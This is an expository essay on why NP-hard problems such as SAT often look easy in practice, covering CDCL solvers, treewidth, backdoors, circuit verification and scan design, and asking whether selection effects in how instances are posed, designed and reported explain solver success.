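# Selection effects behind the impression that real-world problems are easy

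## Why hard problems look easy in practice, and the objection from selection

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. It is best known for identifying many problems, such as route planning, timetabling and checking computer chips, for which nobody has a fast general method and most theorists believe none exists. Yet software solves instances of these problems every day, including enormous ones. Some computer scientists conclude that the problems that arise in practice are mostly easy, though the worst cases may be hard.

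The selection objection to that conclusion is that the problems we see may be a poor sample of all problems, because people use computers on problems they expect to solve, build artifacts they can check, and report successes more often than failures. The dispute bears on the broader benign-world claim that computational hardness will seldom stop a capable agent from reaching its goals.

### Instances, worst cases and a formula solved by hand

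An instance is one concrete case of a general problem. For example, the travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and a map of particular cities is an instance of it. Theorists usually judge an algorithm by its worst performance on any input of a given size. *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2018) describes this as a specific modelling choice. A problem is hard in the worst case if no fast algorithm solves every instance of it, where "fast" means that the running time grows like some fixed power of the size (n² or n³, say) and not like 2ⁿ. This doesn't imply that any particular instance is hard, since a program can quickly solve one map by storing the best route and printing it, even though it would be useless on all other maps.

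A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard, in the worst case, as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. SAT is also NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and its own solutions are quick to check. An algorithm that solved every instance of SAT quickly would yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems. It would also prove that P = NP, which few theorists expect to be true.

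Malik and Zhang (2009), in *Boolean satisfiability from Theoretical hardness to Practical success*, work through a formula with four variables:

(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₄)

Here ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Each bracket is a clause, and every clause has to hold. The four variables have sixteen possible assignments. If we guess that x₁ is true, the first clause holds only if x₂ is false. The second clause then holds only if x₃ is false, and the third then holds only if x₄ is false. The last clause already holds because x₁ is true, so one guess and three forced values solve the instance.

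Some formulas have no solution. In (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), each clause rules out a different one of the four possible assignments, so none is left. Chip designers usually hope for this outcome. They encode the statement "some input makes this circuit misbehave" as a formula, and if no assignment satisfies it, the circuit is free of that fault.

A solver is a general program that searches for exact solutions to instances of a hard problem. Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). They guess and follow forced moves as above. After each dead end, they identify which values together caused it and add a clause forbidding that combination. In a larger example from Malik and Zhang, setting x₃ and x₇ to true and x₈ to false leads to a contradiction, so the solver adds the clause (¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₇ ∨ x₈) and never tries that combination again, whatever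 values the other variables take.

### The gap between theory and practice

A formula with a million variables has 2^1,000,000 possible assignments. Malik and Zhang estimate that a solver may visit a billion points of the search tree in about a day, a negligible number by comparison, yet in 2009 they already counted such formulas as within reach. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) note in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that CDCL solvers now routinely handle instances with millions of variables and clauses from hardware verification, software analysis and planning. No proven guarantee comes near this performance. The fastest worst-case algorithm that Ryan Williams lists in his slides *Substructure in SAT* has a bound of roughly 1.308ⁿ steps for formulas with n variables and three variables per clause, which is about 10¹¹⁶ steps for a thousand variables.

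The record is not uniformly good, though. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, took 766 families of formulas from a hardware-checking benchmark. Each family encodes one question about a circuit, namely whether a fault can occur within K clock steps, for every K from 1 to 100. They then measured how solving time grew with K. It grew linearly in 333 families, polynomially in 268 and exponentially in 148, and 17 fitted no category. So on industrial material, with a solver of the successful kind, almost one family in five showed the growth that worst-case theory would lead one to fear. (They had switched off some of the solver's simplification routines, and an ordinary run might do better.)

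An obvious candidate for what separates easy formulas from hard ones is treewidth, a number that measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A formula's graph has a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. If this graph is a tree, removing one point splits it into parts that a program can handle separately, as long as it stores the result for each part with the removed variable true and with it false. In a graph of treewidth w, the program has to store results for up to w + 1 variables at once, so its tables have up to 2ʷ⁺¹ rows. That is 64 rows at treewidth 5 and about 2 quadrillion at treewidth 50. For a fixed small treewidth, the total time grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

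The evidence is against treewidth as the explanation. Singh and colleagues point out that industrial formulas typically have large treewidth, yet CDCL solvers cope with them. In the hardware families, each formula is a chain of near-identical copies of a circuit. An algorithm built to exploit treewidth would scale linearly on all of these families, but Zhang and colleagues found that CDCL scales exponentially on 148 of them. *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* (2026) refines the idea by considering formulas that become tree-like only after a program has fixed a few well-chosen variables, and proves that some of these can be solved quickly. But no measure of structure has yet been accepted as a general account of why solvers succeed. This leaves room for the selection objection, because without knowing what makes the solved instances easy, we cannot tell whether untried instances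 share it.

### A friendly world

Ed Clarke, a Turing Award winner who had worked on hardware verification for about three decades, maintained at a 2009 workshop that solvers easily handle all the SAT instances that arise naturally in practice. Richard Lipton reports this in *SAT Solvers* (2009), a blog post written with much help from the complexity theorist Paul Beame. Beame advised some skepticism about Clarke's view. Before turning to SAT, the verification community had been working on problems from a class that theorists believe is even harder, so SAT came as a relief. Solvers also fail, and nobody understood why.

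Bart Selman made a broader suggestion, quoted by Williams, that our world may be "friendly enough" to make many typical reasoning tasks solvable in polynomial time, and that this challenges the value of the worst-case view. In *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity*, Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003) proposed a possible mechanism. They suggested that practical instances contain small "backdoors", sets of variables that, once set correctly, let a simple, fast procedure solve the rest. If a formula with n variables has a backdoor of size k, trying every set of k variables with every assignment takes about C(n, k) · 2ᵏ runs of the simple procedure. For a thousand variables and a backdoor of three, that is about 1.3 billion runs, which is feasible, whereas there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments to the full formula. In random formulas, the smallest backdoors for the standard simple procedures generally contain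 a fixed fraction of all the variables. The proposal fits the idea that real instances are special, but later measurements count against it. Singh and colleagues cite studies in which industrial instances often had large backdoors and backdoor size was only weakly related to solving time.

Lance Fortnow makes the broadest version of this claim. Russell Impagliazzo imagined "Pessiland", a world in which hard problems are everywhere but cryptography is impossible. In *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2021), Fortnow says the actual world is heading for the opposite, "Optiland", where people can solve many of the toughest NP-complete problems in practice while their ciphers stay safe. His *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) again places us in Optiland and credits AI and other advances in computing for getting us there.

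Clarke was talking about verification, Selman about typical reasoning and Fortnow about computing at large. Each generalized from solved instances, and each conclusion went further beyond the evidence than the last. A simple objection undermines this inference. A reader commented on Fortnow's 2021 post that factoring large numbers is no harder than SAT in practice, and that people just care about easy instances of SAT and hard instances of factoring. Size is no guide to difficulty either, since another comment describes a formula with fewer than ten thousand variables whose solution would break a standard cipher.

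### The objection from selection

Lipton listed four possible reasons why real SAT instances are easy. They might be disordered enough to behave like random formulas, many of which are easy. They might have small treewidth. They might inherit some modular structure from the circuits they describe, meaning a division into parts with few connections between them. Or, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian suggested to him, they "may have been selected to be easy to solve", as when a designer at Intel keeps revising a circuit until the solver can check it. Lipton called this a kind of natural selection.

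Treewidth and modularity are properties that an instance might have, while selection explains why the instances we see have a helpful property. In an exchange below the post, Robert Harper proposed that solvers may succeed because people give them questions that never needed the full power of SAT. Lipton answered with a parable. Suppose that someone keeps giving you graphs to colour with four colours so that no two neighbours match. The problem is NP-hard, yet you always succeed, because every graph you are given is planar (it can be drawn flat without crossing lines) and every planar graph has such a colouring. You have never heard of planarity, so you don't know why you succeed. Your success is evidence about how that person picks graphs, but not about graphs in general.

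Six years later Boaz Barak (2015), in *Is computational hardness the rule or the exception?*, extended the question from SAT to other fields. Cryptographers like him assume a problem is hard until someone shows otherwise, algorithm designers assume the reverse, and people who work with solvers sometimes call a problem easy even after a proof that it is hard. In economics, finding a market equilibrium looks computationally hard, yet markets keep milk on the shelves. One way to reconcile these views is to treat cryptography as the exception, because cryptographers design their instances to be hard. Barak then asked whether the other fields design theirs to be easy. Model checking verifies systems that people built to be correct and could perhaps have verified by hand with enough effort. Most machine learning tasks are ones humans can already do. Societies may choose simple rules of exchange,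 such as a posted price for milk, because complicated contracts would make equilibrium intractable.

Barak offered a counting argument that problems are normally hard. There are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ different yes-or-no functions of n binary inputs, and far fewer short programs, so almost every function has no short program that computes it. The argument is sound, but a function picked at random has no short description either, and nobody will ever ask a computer to evaluate it. This leaves open whether the problems that people can state are also typically hard, and Barak said he did not know.

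The most interesting objection came in the comments, where a reader signing as Sanjeev suggested that problems with real-valued quantities may become hard precisely in ranges where solving them would be of little use. If so, the solved instances are still a biased sample, but they are biased towards the instances that matter, which an optimist could accept. Barak found the idea very interesting and wondered why it should be true. He again offered selection as a reason, since much of machine learning imitates what humans do, and evolution had already found a way for humans to do it.

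### Four filters and their predictions

"Selection" covers several processes that have little in common. A selection filter is any process that makes observers more or less likely to encounter easy instances than hard ones. Four such filters matter for the cases below, and each implies something different about a sample that has not passed through it.

The posing filter acts before any solver runs, when somebody decides whether a question is worth asking. One form of this filter has been proved to exist. Training a program on an NP-hard problem requires instances labelled with their correct answers. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) proves that no efficient method can generate all such labelled instances, and that those it does generate come from an easier sub-problem. The proof relies on the standard assumption that some "no" answers have no short proof.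 The random choices that led the generator to an instance also serve as a short proof of its answer, so if the generator could reach every instance, every "no" would have a short proof. In the paper's experiment, a model did very well on unseen test data from the same generator because it had learnt to exploit a quirk of the generating method. The theorem covers only part of the filter, because the easier sub-problem may still be hard and an engineer who submits a formula does not know the answer beforehand.

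In everyday research, the posing filter removes problems that are too easy as well as those that are too hard. As another of Barak's commenters observed, people spend their time on problems at the current frontier of hardness. If so, a list of everything people wanted to know, drawn up before anyone considered what a solver could do, should contain more hopeless instances and more trivial ones than the solvers' logs.

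When people shape the artifact itself, the resulting problem really is easy. A circuit that engineers revised until a solver could check it is checkable, and so is a program whose author had a simple reason in mind for why it works. If this design filter is at work, artifacts of the same kind and size made without any need to check them should give harder instances. Williams argues that if everything we verify has such extreme structure, theory would predict that we are missing a wide range of more efficient and more secure designs. It is a separate question whether a capable agent could shape its own surroundings in the same way.

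The reporting filter distorts the count of successes without changing the instances themselves. If it is at work, the success rate on the same problems should fall once someone publishes every attempt. Fortnow concedes as much for mathematics, where he estimates that for every AI proof there are hundreds of problems on which people have tried AI without progress. Reporting can also favour hard instances. According to *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026), curators of benchmark libraries keep replacing their collections as solvers improve and once-challenging instances become easy.

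Evolution filters proteins without anyone intending it. Organisms depend on proteins that fold reliably into a working shape, so a chain of amino acids that doesn't is unlikely to survive in a genome. If this is why natural proteins are tractable, proteins from species nobody has studied should be tractable too, but chains that no organism ever needed should not be.

Testing any of these predictions requires a sample without the filter, and random instances are not a suitable substitute. One reader of Lipton's post asked what probability measure people have in mind when they talk about "most" SAT problems. Beame replied that the random formulas on which some methods do well have properties untypical of anything people want to solve. Random draws also do not show how hard instances can get. *Hard Instances on Demand* used an optimiser to search for hard instances of four NP-hard problems.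 For all four, it found instances harder than the hardest one from a random draw with the same budget, and for three of them the difference was a factor of ten or more. The useful comparison is with instances that arose from the same need and skipped only the filter in question, such as a circuit that nobody revised to help the solver.

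## Circuit designs that are revised until they can be checked

We start with chip design because Venkatasubramanian suspected selection there. To judge how far engineers revise circuits to suit the solver, we need to know what the solver receives and what the engineers do when it fails.

### From a circuit to a formula

A digital circuit consists of gates joined by wires, each of which carries true or false. To turn a circuit into a formula, a program creates one variable for each wire and a few clauses for each gate. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c, the clauses are (a ∨ ¬c), (b ∨ ¬c) and (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c). The first two make c false if either input is false, and the third makes c true if both inputs are true. An assignment that satisfies the clauses for every gate describes one way the circuit can behave.

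Suppose an engineer has a simple design that computes f = a ∧ (b ∨ c), and a colleague has built another, g = (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c), that should compute the same function. A program connects both designs to the same inputs, forming a circuit called a miter, and adds two clauses, (f ∨ g) and (¬f ∨ ¬g), which both hold only if the outputs differ. Any assignment that satisfies the resulting formula gives an input on which the designs disagree, and if there is no such assignment, the designs are equivalent. Malik and Zhang describe the same test for any two signals in a circuit.

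With p for b ∨ c, q for a ∧ b and r for a ∧ c, the formula has eight variables and seventeen clauses. A CDCL solver might deal with it like this:

1. The solver guesses that b is true, which forces p to be true.
2. It guesses that c is false, which forces r to be false.
3. It guesses that a is true. Then f is true because a and p are, q is true because a and b are, and g is true because q is. But f and g have to differ, so this is a dead end. The solver traces the forced values back, finds that a and b alone caused the contradiction, and adds the clause (¬a ∨ ¬b).
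4. The guess about c played no part, so the solver drops it and returns to the point just after step 1. There the new clause forces a to be false. Then f, q and r are false, so g is false too, and the outputs agree again. The value of a is enough to cause this, so the solver adds the clause (a).
5. No guesses remain. Since a has to be true, (¬a ∨ ¬b) makes b false, and q is then false. The solver guesses that c is true, which makes p, f, r and g true. That is a third dead end, and the solver adds (¬c).
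6. With c false, p, f, r and g are all false. The outputs agree and there is no guess left to undo, so the formula has no solution and the two designs are equivalent.

Malik and Zhang call the jump in step 4 non-chronological backtracking. It saves the solver from retrying values of c that make no difference. Here an engineer could have tried all eight inputs, but a circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. If the colleague had left out the last AND gate and built (a ∧ b) ∨ c, the solver would have found a disagreement, for instance when a is false and c is true.

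For a circuit with memory, the program makes one copy of the circuit for each clock step and connects each copy to the next. Engineers already narrow their question at this stage so that the program can handle it. They want to know whether every request eventually gets a response, but Malik and Zhang explain that propositional logic has no tractable way to express "eventually". So engineers ask whether a response comes within k steps, for some small k.

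### Making stored bits easy to reach

A correct design can still yield a defective chip, so manufacturers apply test inputs to finished chips. Automatic test pattern generation (ATPG) is the search for inputs that expose defects. In the usual model, a defect is a wire stuck at true or false. An ATPG program joins the good circuit to a copy with the stuck wire, as in the miter above, and any satisfying assignment is a test for that defect.

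Memory makes circuits much harder to test. A 32-bit counter that starts at zero takes 2³¹ clock steps, over two billion, to turn on its top bit, so a defect that shows only when that bit is on stays hidden until then. Engineers first tried case-by-case fixes, but according to the lecture slides *Design for Testability*, it was still quite difficult to catch more than 90% of faults.

The lasting solution was to change the circuits. In *Method Of Level Sensitive Testing A Functional Logic System*, Eichelberger (1973) patented a system whose storage could be loaded and unloaded independently of the normal inputs and outputs. *A Logic Design Structure for LSI Testability* (1977) set out a general method of this kind, which IBM adopted in the late 1970s as level-sensitive scan design. The method requires that a circuit's correct operation not depend on how fast signals rise or travel, and that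 every storage element outside the memory arrays also be able to work as part of a shift register, a chain along which bits move one place per clock step.

To run a test, the engineer shifts a chosen state into the chain, applies the inputs, runs the circuit for one step and shifts the result out. Setting the counter's top bit now takes at most 32 steps. The program that generates tests treats each stored bit as an extra input and an extra output, so it can work as if the circuit had no memory.

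UMBC's course notes *Design for Testability and Scan* require that every flip-flop (a one-bit storage element) be controllable from the chip's own inputs, that designers rework any clock gated by internal logic, and that they set aside a pin for testing. The industry accepted these constraints, and *Scan design techniques* recounts that engineers soon saw such methods as the only way to cope with the growing complexity of chips. This is the clearest case of a design filter in electronics. Generating tests for arbitrary circuits with memory is as hard as it ever was, but manufacturers now design their chips so that they seldom need to do it.

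### Why is ATPG easy?

Scan design doesn't fully explain why testing is easy in practice, because finding a test for a circuit without memory is still NP-complete. In *Why is ATPG easy?*, Prasad, Chong and Keutzer (1999) generated about 11,000 formulas from two standard collections of benchmark circuits, some with over 15,000 variables. A SAT-based test generator solved more than 90% of them in under a hundredth of a second each. On the rest, its running time grew roughly with the cube of the formula's size, as T. W. Williams and K. Parker had claimed for ATPG in 1979.

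Prasad and colleagues first considered existing explanations. One was that ATPG formulas belong to a class that backtracking solves quickly on average. They treated this only as a hint, because the class also contains formulas that no circuit produces, and the ATPG formulas could be the hard members of the class.

Their own explanation uses a quantity called cut-width. When the circuit's gates and inputs are placed in a row, the width of that ordering is the largest number of wires that cross any gap between neighbours. The cut-width is the smallest width that any ordering achieves. A simplified solver shows why a small width helps. It assigns the variables from left to right and stores every remaining sub-formula it has found to be unsolvable. The values on the left can affect the right only through the wires that cross the gap. In one of the paper's examples, five variables lie to the left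 of a gap, with 32 possible assignments, but only one wire crosses it, so very few different sub-formulas can remain on the right. The solver needs to refute each of them only once.

For a circuit with one output, n variables and cut-width W, in which each wire feeds at most k gates, this gives a running time of at most about

n · 2^(2kW).

If W grows in proportion to n, the bound is exponential. If W is log₂ n, then 2^(2kW) equals n^(2k), and the bound becomes n^(2k+1), which is polynomial for any fixed k. If W is a larger fixed multiple of log₂ n, the bound is still polynomial, with a larger exponent. Adding the faulty copy keeps the bound polynomial in these cases, since the joined circuit has a width of at most 2W + 2. A circuit with several outputs can be treated one output at a time.

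To see how W grows in real circuits, Prasad and colleagues estimated it for 48 circuits from one collection and 9 from the other. Each possible fault gave a separate data point, for a total of 18,704. In both collections, a logarithmic curve fitted the growth better than a straight line or a power curve.

This is good evidence that the benchmark circuits have a property that makes them easy, but it has gaps. The bound is loose. With k = 2 and W = log₂ n, it allows around 10²¹ steps for 15,000 variables, so it explains how solving time grows but not why it is only hundredths of a second. The team also left out three circuits, one because they considered it degenerate and two, C3540 and C6288, because their method of estimating widths did not work on them. C6288 is a multiplier, a kind of circuit often built as a square grid of adders. The width of such a grid grows like the square root of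 its size, much faster than the logarithm, so C6288 might well have broken the pattern. The team found the same logarithmic growth in much larger artificial circuits, but they had set the generator to imitate the benchmarks, so any effect of selection on the benchmarks would carry over to the artificial circuits.

Prasad and colleagues did not think the small width resulted from designing for the tool, since designers do not usually have the layout of connections in mind. They did note that speed and size limit how many inputs a gate can have. It seems that engineers adopted scan deliberately to make testing easier, while the remaining logic is narrow for other reasons. *Why is Combinational ATPG Efficiently Solvable for Practical VLSI Circuits?* (Prasad, Chong and Keutzer, 2001), the later version of the paper, restricts the claim in its title to "combinational" circuits, meaning those without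 memory. The result also does not explain why CDCL can handle the wide formulas typical of other verification work. For those, researchers have proposed other kinds of structure, including modularity and "proofdoors".

### Easy problems in disguise

In a comment on *SAT Solvers*, Robert Harper doubted that these tasks need the full power of SAT. He suggested that engineers may use solvers just because the technology is available, and that with more ingenuity they might have found a fast method of their own. Another reader added that people had solved these circuit problems by puzzling over them before there were solvers.

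Harper is right about circuits of logarithmic width, because the caching method above is fast for them. For wide formulas, he is conjecturing that a fast method exists, and nobody has supplied one. Malik and Zhang observe that using an off-the-shelf solver is often much easier than developing a special tool, even where the special tool would be quicker. Harper's doubt also doesn't weaken the optimist's case, because if the problems people need to solve are not really SAT problems, the hardness of SAT doesn't make them hard. That is roughly the benign-world claim.

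A reader called kunal suggested that verification might be easy because a programmer normally has in mind a simple reason why the program is correct. People are bad at keeping track of a hundred things at once, so this reason probably splits into a small number of cases, and a computer only has to go through them. Lipton liked the idea and connected it with the selection of circuits. A circuit designer also has some reason to expect the circuit to work, and if that reason is short, the solver's task is to rediscover a short proof.

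The argument has a weak step, because a solver may be unable to find a short proof even when one exists. Singh and colleagues cite a recent result that finding a short refutation in resolution, the proof system that underlies CDCL, is NP-hard even when there is one. In practice, solvers also miss proofs that people find obvious. Shifting a binary number M places to the left multiplies it by 2ᴹ, so shifting A by M places and B by N places and then multiplying them gives the same result as multiplying A by B and shifting the product by M + N places, provided no bits are lost. The poster for *Automating Datapath Verification and Bug Correction via Equality Saturation* shows this pair of designs. An equivalence checker had produced no result on them after 24 hours, but it confirmed that they were equivalent in 0.1 seconds when two intermediate designs were added to break up the comparison.

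Designers may not have the short reason either. The ZipCPU blogger (2020) can prove that properties of his own processor always hold, using arguments that span only 8 to 18 clock steps. He says he could do the same for other people's processors only in theory, because he would have to understand them more deeply than their designers ever did. Sullerey, in *Design Guidelines for Formal Verification*, recommends that designers write down the facts they relied on when building a block, for example that a certain queue can never be full. Such facts are often simpler to prove than the final property, and they guide the tool towards it. Both cases suggest that the short reason helps most when somebody has written it down, whereas kunal's argument works only if the solver benefits from a reason that is still in the designer's head.

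### What engineers change when a check fails

Sullerey, who works at Juniper Networks, wants designers to consider the checking tool's limits from the start. One example is a block that receives Ethernet packets, discards those that are malformed or too short, and reads the headers of the rest. If a single piece of control logic does all of this at once, every property depends on every kind of packet. Splitting the work into three successive stages lets the tool check each stage on the assumption that the previous one works correctly. Another example is a processor pipeline. Allowing one thread to have two instructions in the pipeline at the same time adds few gates but makes the design much harder to check. Several copies of a pipeline that doesn't allow this have far more gates but are still easier to check.

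These are cases of the loop that Venkatasubramanian described, which also operates outside verification. Another reader of Lipton's post worked on routing the wires of a chip, which involves an NP-complete problem. He explained that engineers write the program that places the components, an earlier step, with a secondary aim of making the routing easier. Lipton wondered whether every practical design might have another one "nearby" that a solver can check efficiently. If so, an engineer could always avoid a hard instance by changing the design slightly.

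Many of the accommodations, however, leave the chip unchanged and alter what the tool has to prove. For a scheduler with about 4,000 clients, Sullerey suggests checking a version whose basic units handle 4 clients instead of 16 and whose counters have 3 bits instead of 8. *Formal Verification of Macro-op Cache for Arm Cortex-A77 and its Successor CPU* advises shrinking certain table-like structures to two entries in the checked model, on the grounds that 99% of the bugs there do not depend on a particular entry. Success on the small model is useful evidence about the full circuit, but the solver's log then records success on a formula that was easier than the question about the full circuit.

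Commercial pressure works against the design filter. In *Automating Datapath Verification and Bug Correction via Equality Saturation*, Morini, Coward and colleagues report from Intel that performance and correctness often conflict. To save power and area and gain speed, designers use increasingly complex arithmetic circuits, which are harder to verify. Morini and colleagues describe inconclusive checks as "very common" in practice and say that resolving them is often slow manual work. In *Datapath Verification via Word-Level E-Graph Rewriting*, Coward, Morini and colleagues (2023) also attribute the difficulty to the intense optimisation of such circuits.

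Intel's engineers keep the optimisation and write a series of intermediate designs between the plain reference and the optimised circuit, proving that each is equivalent to the next. Morini and colleagues automated this with a program, Roverify, that applies rewriting rules, such as replacing a × 2 with a + a, until the two designs share more signals. They tried it on six pairs of designs. For one calculation from video compression, doubling the number of terms from four to eight raised the checker's time without Roverify from about 8 seconds to 93. With Roverify, the eight-term version took 14.5 seconds in total. For one pair supplied by Intel, the checker alone gave no answer in 24 hours, but with Roverify the whole process took 0.24 seconds. On the easiest pair, Roverify added more time than it saved.

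If the design filter is real, circuits made without regard to checking should be harder to check. Heavily optimised arithmetic circuits come close to such a sample, and they are harder for the tools to check. But most of the difficulty disappeared once people supplied rules for getting from one design to the other. These rules came mostly from the engineers' experience with checking tools and test cases, and many of them reverse common optimisations. So in these examples the difficulty lay in finding the proof, and knowing how people optimise circuits was enough to find it. Six examples, chosen by the people who built the tool, cannot show that this is true of optimised circuits in general.

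### Faulty designs

Paul Beame replied to the short-proof argument in the same discussion. He granted that experience partly supports it, since correct systems are commonly easy to verify and the real difficulty comes from buggy ones. A designer may have a simple idea of how something should work, but a bug in it can be very hard to find. Engineers have to correct those bugs, so they cannot give up on the hard cases.

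The reply points out that the short-proof argument leaves out faulty circuits. A simple reason why a circuit works can guide a solver to the conclusion that no bad input exists. But if the circuit is faulty, the solver has to find a bad input, and the designer's reason for thinking the circuit works may even lead the solver away from it. Kunal had allowed for bugs by supposing that only a few behaviours are relevant to them and that programmers can identify these, but a designer who has made an unnoticed mistake may not know which behaviours are relevant.

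Experience at Intel supports Beame on the consequences of such cases. *An Experience of Complex Design Validation*, by Agbaria, Carmi and colleagues, describes work on two processor blocks that were too complex for a full formal proof. After many weeks of intensive simulation and conventional formal checks, Intel's engineers believed the blocks were mature. The team then found more bugs in the designs and in the material used to check them, some of them critical. They had given up on exhaustive proof and instead guided the solver through intermediate goals. For example, to examine a queue that takes 200 clock steps to fill, an engineer directs the solver to find a state where the queue is a quarter full, then half full, then three-quarters full, starting a fresh search from each state. The search time then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially. However,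 a search that finds no bug proves nothing about the paths it did not take.

Beame also said that when a system seems hard to verify, that is some evidence that it has a bug. He did not claim this always holds, and the Intel arithmetic is a counterexample, since the pair that the checker could not verify in 24 hours was correct. Some bugs are also easy to diagnose. When Morini and colleagues gave a companion program a circuit in which one sum was a bit too narrow to hold its result, the program identified the correction in under 0.12 seconds. Both faults and optimisation seem to make some circuits hard to check, but not all.

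Agbaria and colleagues also report that hardware projects drop many important new features because engineers cannot verify them in a reasonable time. This is the kind of selection the objection describes, and it hides hard instances more thoroughly than revision does, because a feature abandoned early may never become a formula, while a revised circuit is still given to a solver. Intel, however, kept the two processor blocks even though a full proof was out of reach. Such a block is recorded as a hard case only if somebody reports that the proof failed.

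## Whether modular design explains easy formulas

Lipton suggested several possible reasons why formulas are easy, including a modular structure that they inherit from circuits. If he was right about modularity, many designs would suit the solver without revision, because engineers already divide large designs into parts. They could hardly build or understand them otherwise.

### Simon's argument

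The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave the classic account of why complex systems have parts in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the elements within each part interact strongly and the parts interact only weakly with each other. One of his examples is a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions within them. Heat evens out quickly inside a room and slowly between rooms, so after a while one temperature reading per room describes the building well.

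Simon also offered a reason why such systems should be common. He imagined two watchmakers, each assembling watches of about a thousand parts. One builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts and loses little work when a customer interrupts him. The other's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption, so he rarely finishes one. Simon thought evolution favours systems with stable intermediate parts in much the same way.

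He then considered the reverse explanation. If there are important systems that are complex without being hierarchical, he wrote, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. This is a general form of the selection objection. Under either explanation, the systems that people describe in formulas would be modular, so we cannot tell which explanation is right by finding modular formulas.

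In *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) apply Simon's idea to SAT. They expect formulas that describe human-built systems to inherit the systems' modular and hierarchical structure, and suggest that this partly explains why solvers handle these formulas well. The explanation requires that designs pass their structure on to formulas and that formulas with that structure are easy to solve.

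### Measuring modularity

The usual measure is modularity, written Q. It applies to the same graph as treewidth, in which lines join variables that share a clause. Given some division of the points into groups, Q is the fraction of lines that fall inside groups, minus the fraction that would do so if somebody rewired the lines at random while leaving each point with the same number of line ends. If the graph has m lines, and group i has mᵢ lines inside it and dᵢ line ends attached to its points, then

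Q = Σ [ mᵢ/m − (dᵢ/2m)² ].

Two triangles joined by a single line have seven lines in total, six of them inside the triangles, and each triangle has seven of the fourteen line ends. With the triangles as groups, Q = 6/7 − (1/2)² − (1/2)² = 5/14, or about 0.36. Putting all six points in one group gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. A poor division, with the two points on the joining line as one group and each remaining pair as its own group, gives a Q of only about 0.08. The modularity of a graph is the highest Q that any division achieves.

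Finding the best division is NP-hard, so researchers settle for a good one. In the Louvain method, a program starts with every point in its own group and moves points one at a time to whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most. When no move helps, it treats each group as a single point and repeats. The Q it finds may be lower than the true maximum but never higher.

Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues (2016), in *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances*, used this method on the industrial formulas from a 2013 solver competition. They weighted the lines so that long clauses counted no more than short ones. In all but one of the families of formulas they measured, average Q was between 0.56 and 0.97, and it was typically around 0.8. Values above 0.7 are rare in other kinds of network. Random formulas with three variables per clause, generated at the hardest ratio of clauses to variables,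 scored between 0.15 and 0.19. Nearly all the variables in the industrial formulas belonged to one connected piece, so the formulas were not just collections of separate problems.

Formulas from real applications are unusually modular. These measurements do not show whether the groups match the modules a designer intended, or whether the modularity is related to solving time.

### Does modularity predict solving time?

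Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) ran the most direct test, reported in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*. They collected about 7,000 formulas, including some 1,200 from applications and 5,000 generated by a software-testing program, and fitted statistical models to see how much of the variation in the logarithm of solving time various measures could explain.

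On the application formulas, a model using only the numbers of variables and clauses accounted for 3% of the variation in solving time. Adding Q and the number of groups raised this to 6%, and adding treewidth instead raised it to 5%. The best combination of five measures, which included Q, reached 29%. On the formulas from software testing, size alone accounted for 84%, and adding the grouping measures raised this to 86%. These figures come from somewhat different subsets of formulas, since some measures were too slow to compute, but no single measure came close to explaining solving time on the application formulas.

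An earlier study by Newsham and colleagues found a notably stronger link. Zulkoski and colleagues point out that it pooled application, crafted and random formulas without simplifying them first. Pooling can produce a correlation by itself. Application formulas had an average Q of 0.75 and random ones 0.14, and random formulas are usually much harder for their size. Q would therefore correlate with solving time across the pool even if it made no difference within either kind.

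Li and colleagues suspected that a single division into groups was too crude. Their program divides the graph to maximise Q, divides each group in the same way, and continues until no further division helps. They then computed 49 measures, such as the size of the smallest groups and the number of lines between groups at each level. A model based on these measures accounted for 83% of the variation in solving time across all formulas, 74% among verification problems alone, and 48% among cryptographic problems alone.

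This is much better than 6%, but the improvement cannot all be attributed to the hierarchy. Li and colleagues used a more flexible kind of model, and some of their measures, such as the ratio of clauses to variables, were older ones unrelated to groups.

Selection also affects both studies. Li and colleagues started with 10,869 formulas but trained their model on only 1,880, leaving out those the solver had failed to finish in 5,000 seconds and those it had solved at once. Zulkoski and colleagues fitted their best model for application formulas to 420 of them, because one of its measures requires running a solver to completion. Both models therefore describe differences among formulas that a solver can finish, but an optimist needs to know how those formulas differ from the ones it can't finish.

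### Product configuration

Looking at one kind of formula makes it easier to find a cause. In *SAT-based Analysis of Large Real-world Feature Models is Easy*, Liang, Czarnecki and colleagues (2015) examined 15 feature models. A feature model lists the options in a line of products, such as cars or versions of an operating system, and the rules for which options can go together. Designers arrange the options in a tree and add further rules that cut across it, so these formulas come from an explicit hierarchy.

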